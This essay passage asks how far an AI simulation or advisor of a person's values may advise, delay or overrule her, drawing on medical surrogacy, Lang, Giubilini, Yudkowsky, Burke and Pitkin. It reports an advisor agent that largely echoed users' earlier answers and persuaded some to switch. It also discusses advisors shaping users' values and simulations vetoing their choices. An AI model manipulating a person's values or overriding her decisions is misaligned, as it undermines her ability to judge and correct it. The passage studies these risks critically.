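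Setting aside a patient's fears goes further than the Quinlan test, because Karen would still have had all her fears if she had woken briefly. The needle example makes this look safe, since an unconscious patient won't feel the needle she was afraid of. The case is harder when a patient refused blood transfusions partly from religious conviction and partly from fear of what her congregation would think. Whoever decides which was her deeper value makes an assumption that the record may not support and that she can't correct. A surrogate would leave less room for error by predicting her actual choice and setting aside a fear only if she had said she wished it didn't control her.

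There is also some disagreement about who should decide how to use such a tool. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five wouldn't use it because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many of the surrogates thought that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Patients may disagree. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

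### An advisor with two models of its user

Unlike S, someone who asks for advice can respond to it. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an AI advisor that helps people live by their own values. It would model both the user as they are and their "aspirational self", the person they want to become, and then give the advice that seemed most likely to bring the user closer to that self. If a host offers meat to a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to give it up again, the advisor would probably mention that hope.

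Suppose the user replies that they don't want to be a vegetarian at all. Lang considers three explanations. The advisor may have misunderstood them from the start, they may have changed their values, or they may be making excuses because the dinner smells good. An advisor that holds on to the user's earlier values will resist real changes in them, and one that accepts whatever the user now says will help them make excuses. Lang calls this the anchoring problem.

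Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will to distinguish a lapse from a change. She describes a weak-willed person as having a dominant outlook, which they endorse when they deliberate, and a subordinate one, which supplies the reason they act on. Lang's advisor would normally support the dominant outlook, but it couldn't always do so, because a subordinate outlook is sometimes the beginning of a better one. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and an advisor that supported his dominant outlook would have told him to turn Jim in.

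Lang's solution is for the advisor and the user to reason together. Each has to give reasons, and a sudden, major change of values needs more explanation than a small one. He describes a user who is a utilitarian, believing in doing the most good possible, but now finds this too demanding. The advisor might ask whether any of the user's earlier aspirations had seemed too demanding before the user met them. The two might conclude that the user now holds a milder view, on which people must prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the advisor leaves its models unchanged until it learns more.

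*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a "digital ethical twin", a language model trained on what a person has written and done. Giubilini and colleagues object that earlier proposals for moral advisors assume people's values stay the same. In their view, people often discover their values by observing their own behaviour, and their choices can also create new values. An environmentalist whose family lives far away may not know whether the environment or seeing her family matters more to her until she has decided whether to fly.

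The twin would mainly help people see how their values have developed, whereas Lang also wants a way to decide which developments to accept. Ana's twin might point out that as a nurse she never asked whether a patient's pain had a natural cause, and Lang's advisor might then ask whether the covenant fits the person she wants to be. But if Giubilini and colleagues are right that choices help to create values, Ana may have no finished aspirational self to consult before she decides about the wood. Lang accepts something similar when he writes that living up to an aspiration is sometimes a matter of deciding.

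### Whether the advisor shapes the answer

Consulting the real person seems to solve many of the problems with simulations. Nobody has to guess whether Ana would accept an argument, because she can hear it and reply. But if the advisor has persuaded her, her agreement is no longer independent evidence that it simulated her accurately.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025), 15 people across four workshops trained an AI agent to speak for them about resuscitation. Each person read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live. In each scenario, they recorded their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. Participants reported agreeing with the agent in 65 of 75 cases.

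The agent had recommended what they originally chose in only 56 cases. In the other nine, it recommended the opposite and its reasoning persuaded them. Always predicting the most common choice in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75, so the agent was hardly better than that method, although the method requires already knowing the group's answers.

The full set of individual decisions published by Sim and colleagues shows that in 57 of the 60 rounds after the first, the agent recommended whatever the participant had chosen in the previous round. Its prompt contained the participant's latest answers, so it may have been repeating them, even though the patient in the new scenario was in a different condition. Of the 19 recommendations that differed from the participant's choice in that round, 15 repeated the previous choice. At least five of the nine changes of mind must therefore have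 followed a recommendation that gave the person's own previous answer back to them with reasons added.

One participant noticed that the agent "just followed what I want". Another said that it gave her words for what she was feeling. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns that a system that supplies the words also shapes them, so a person may adopt a position that came from the model.

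Lang calls this danger the "interference problem". People may trust an advisor that seems to know them better than they know themselves, accept a false description of their values, and then live up to it. He replies that advertisers, friends and politicians already influence what people value, and that an advisor with no influence would be useless. He also argues that users have at least consented to the advisor's influence and can supervise it. He suggests that advisors by default use only text and put factual claims in neutral terms.

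The reply justifies having an advisor, but it doesn't help Ana tell which of her new opinions came from the advisor. A builder could measure how much the advisor shapes people's answers by having it argue for opposite conclusions with similar people. If most people end up agreeing with whichever side they hear, their agreement is weak evidence of their values. Ana could run a similar test herself by writing down what she thinks and why, then asking one advisor to make the best case for the covenant and another to make the best case against it.

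With these precautions, advice can come from a highly idealized simulation. A version of Ana with much better reasoning may notice that leaving the wood alone will let one invasive shrub kill most of what grows there. Ana can check this with a forester, so she doesn't need to trust the simulation. The advice becomes less useful as it gets harder for her to check, and if she is told only that a much wiser Ana would disapprove, she has little to think about.

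### A distant "no" and a distant "yes"

Veto power takes the choice away from Ana, at least for a while, so it needs a stronger justification. Yudkowsky proposes giving extrapolated wishes against something more weight than wishes for it, and increasing this difference with distance, meaning how hard the wish is to explain to the person today. He imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake.

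The reasoning is easier to see with a formula. Let p be the probability that the simulation is right, G what we gain by following it if it is right, and H the harm of following it if it is wrong. Following it is worthwhile if:

p × G > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (G + H)

Suppose the simulated Ana wants to replace the wood with a carefully designed landscape. If this would do 1 unit of good when she is right and 9 units of harm when she is wrong, the probability that she is right must be above 90% to justify it. Now suppose she only wants to delay the covenant for a year. If a justified delay does 9 units of good and a needless one does 1 unit of harm, a probability above 10% is enough. A simulation with a 50% chance of being right could therefore justify the delay but not the new landscape.

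The numbers are invented, and the result depends on "no" being the option that can be undone, which in medicine it often isn't. Saying no to a respirator can end a patient's life, while saying yes usually leaves time to reconsider, though it may also mean years of treatment the patient would have hated. A veto on helping wild animals would also leave fawns starving while everyone waited. It would be better to apply Yudkowsky's rule to whichever answer keeps more options open.

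The risk of a wrongful veto also grows with the number of plans. If a simulation wrongly objects to one plan in twenty, and Ana makes twenty plans, there is a 64% chance that it will wrongly block at least one of them, assuming its errors are independent. If it can delay a plan and renew the delay every year, it is effectively deciding whether the plan goes ahead.

Yudkowsky moved the rule, within the same essay, from the AI's starting design to a list of features that people might want later, because requiring so much agreement before the AI acts could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct. But he kept the idea that when people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, an AI should leave the question open and ask a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

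### When a representative may disagree

Yudkowsky extends to politics his rule that helpers should accept a friend's informed refusal. He thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes while Fred himself protests. But he doesn't think everyone should simply obey Fred. Fred's protest is a good reason not to act in his name, but it doesn't oblige anyone to give him the means to destroy himself. Giving him a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway when he gets angry, would not help him.

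Political theorists have long argued about the same question. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that he owed them his judgment as well as his hard work, and would be betraying them if he gave up that judgment for their opinion. One of his reasons was that members of Parliament hear the arguments while their voters may be three hundred miles away, and he thought it made little sense to decide before the discussion.

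A simulated Ana who has spent a year on the arguments could say the same to the real Ana. But Burke had to face his voters again, and in 1780 he gave up the seat because he had no prospect of winning it. A simulation that can overrule Ana needs a similar check, and she has to be able to use that check while she still holds the opinions the simulation disagrees with. If the simulation can also persuade her to change those opinions, the check becomes much weaker.

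In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argues that both sides of the argument are partly right. For Pitkin, representing people means acting in their interest in a way that is responsive to them. A representative needs some freedom to judge, because someone who only follows orders is more like a tool. The people represented must also be capable of judging for themselves, because otherwise the representative is only taking care of them, as one would a small child. When the representative and the people disagree, the representative owes them an explanation in terms of their own interests, and shouldn't be at odds with their wishes for long without a good one.

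This suits simulations better than a simple choice between delegates and trustees. A simulation may depart from what Ana says when her answer rests on a mistake she would admit, or when she has asked it to use its judgment. In either case, it must be able to tell her why. The trustee votes cast for invented voters such as Margaret cannot meet this condition.

### Ana's wood

If the simulation only advises Ana, it might tell her that the covenant would stop anyone from treating sick deer or removing the shrub. She can check this with her forester, and she can still sign. Even a version of her that few people would still call Ana could advise her, as long as she knows where its arguments come from.

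A limited veto might also be reasonable. Ana could agree in advance that the simulation may delay any permanent decision about the wood for a month if it predicts that she will regret the decision. The delay should end automatically, and she should be able to end it sooner once she has heard the reasons. A permanent covenant is a good candidate for such a delay, unlike the choice of which fallen tree to clear. If the much-enlarged Ana objects for reasons that nobody can explain, her objection justifies the month's delay but not an extension.

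As long as Ana can answer for herself, the simulation shouldn't sign a different agreement against her will. She may let it handle small matters, such as ordering new nest boxes, and correct its mistakes.

Suppose Ana has a stroke before she signs anything and can no longer make decisions. That winter a disease breaks out among the deer, and her surrogate has to decide whether to treat them. Under the Quinlan test, the surrogate would imagine Ana lucid for an afternoon and aware of the disease, with the values she had before the stroke. The surrogate has some reason to believe she would want the deer treated if her letters show that she opposed interference because she thought wild animals did well without it, but should expect her to refuse if they show that she valued untouched nature for itself.

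The simulated year of thought would have some authority if Ana had left written instructions that, if she ever lost capacity, a simulation should study the question for a year and decide as it then saw fit. The simulation would have to run faster than she could think, because the deer can't wait a year. Without such instructions, her surrogate could use its conclusions as further evidence but shouldn't treat them as her decision. If the letters support both sides, treating the deer for one winter is a smaller commitment for the wood than the covenant would be.

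The medical comparison also has a limit. Karen Quinlan's wishes carried special weight because the treatment was to her own body. The wood belongs to Ana, but the deer have interests in it too, and her neighbours may have to live with the disease. Even a perfect simulation of what she would decide wouldn't show that her decision should prevail over their interests.
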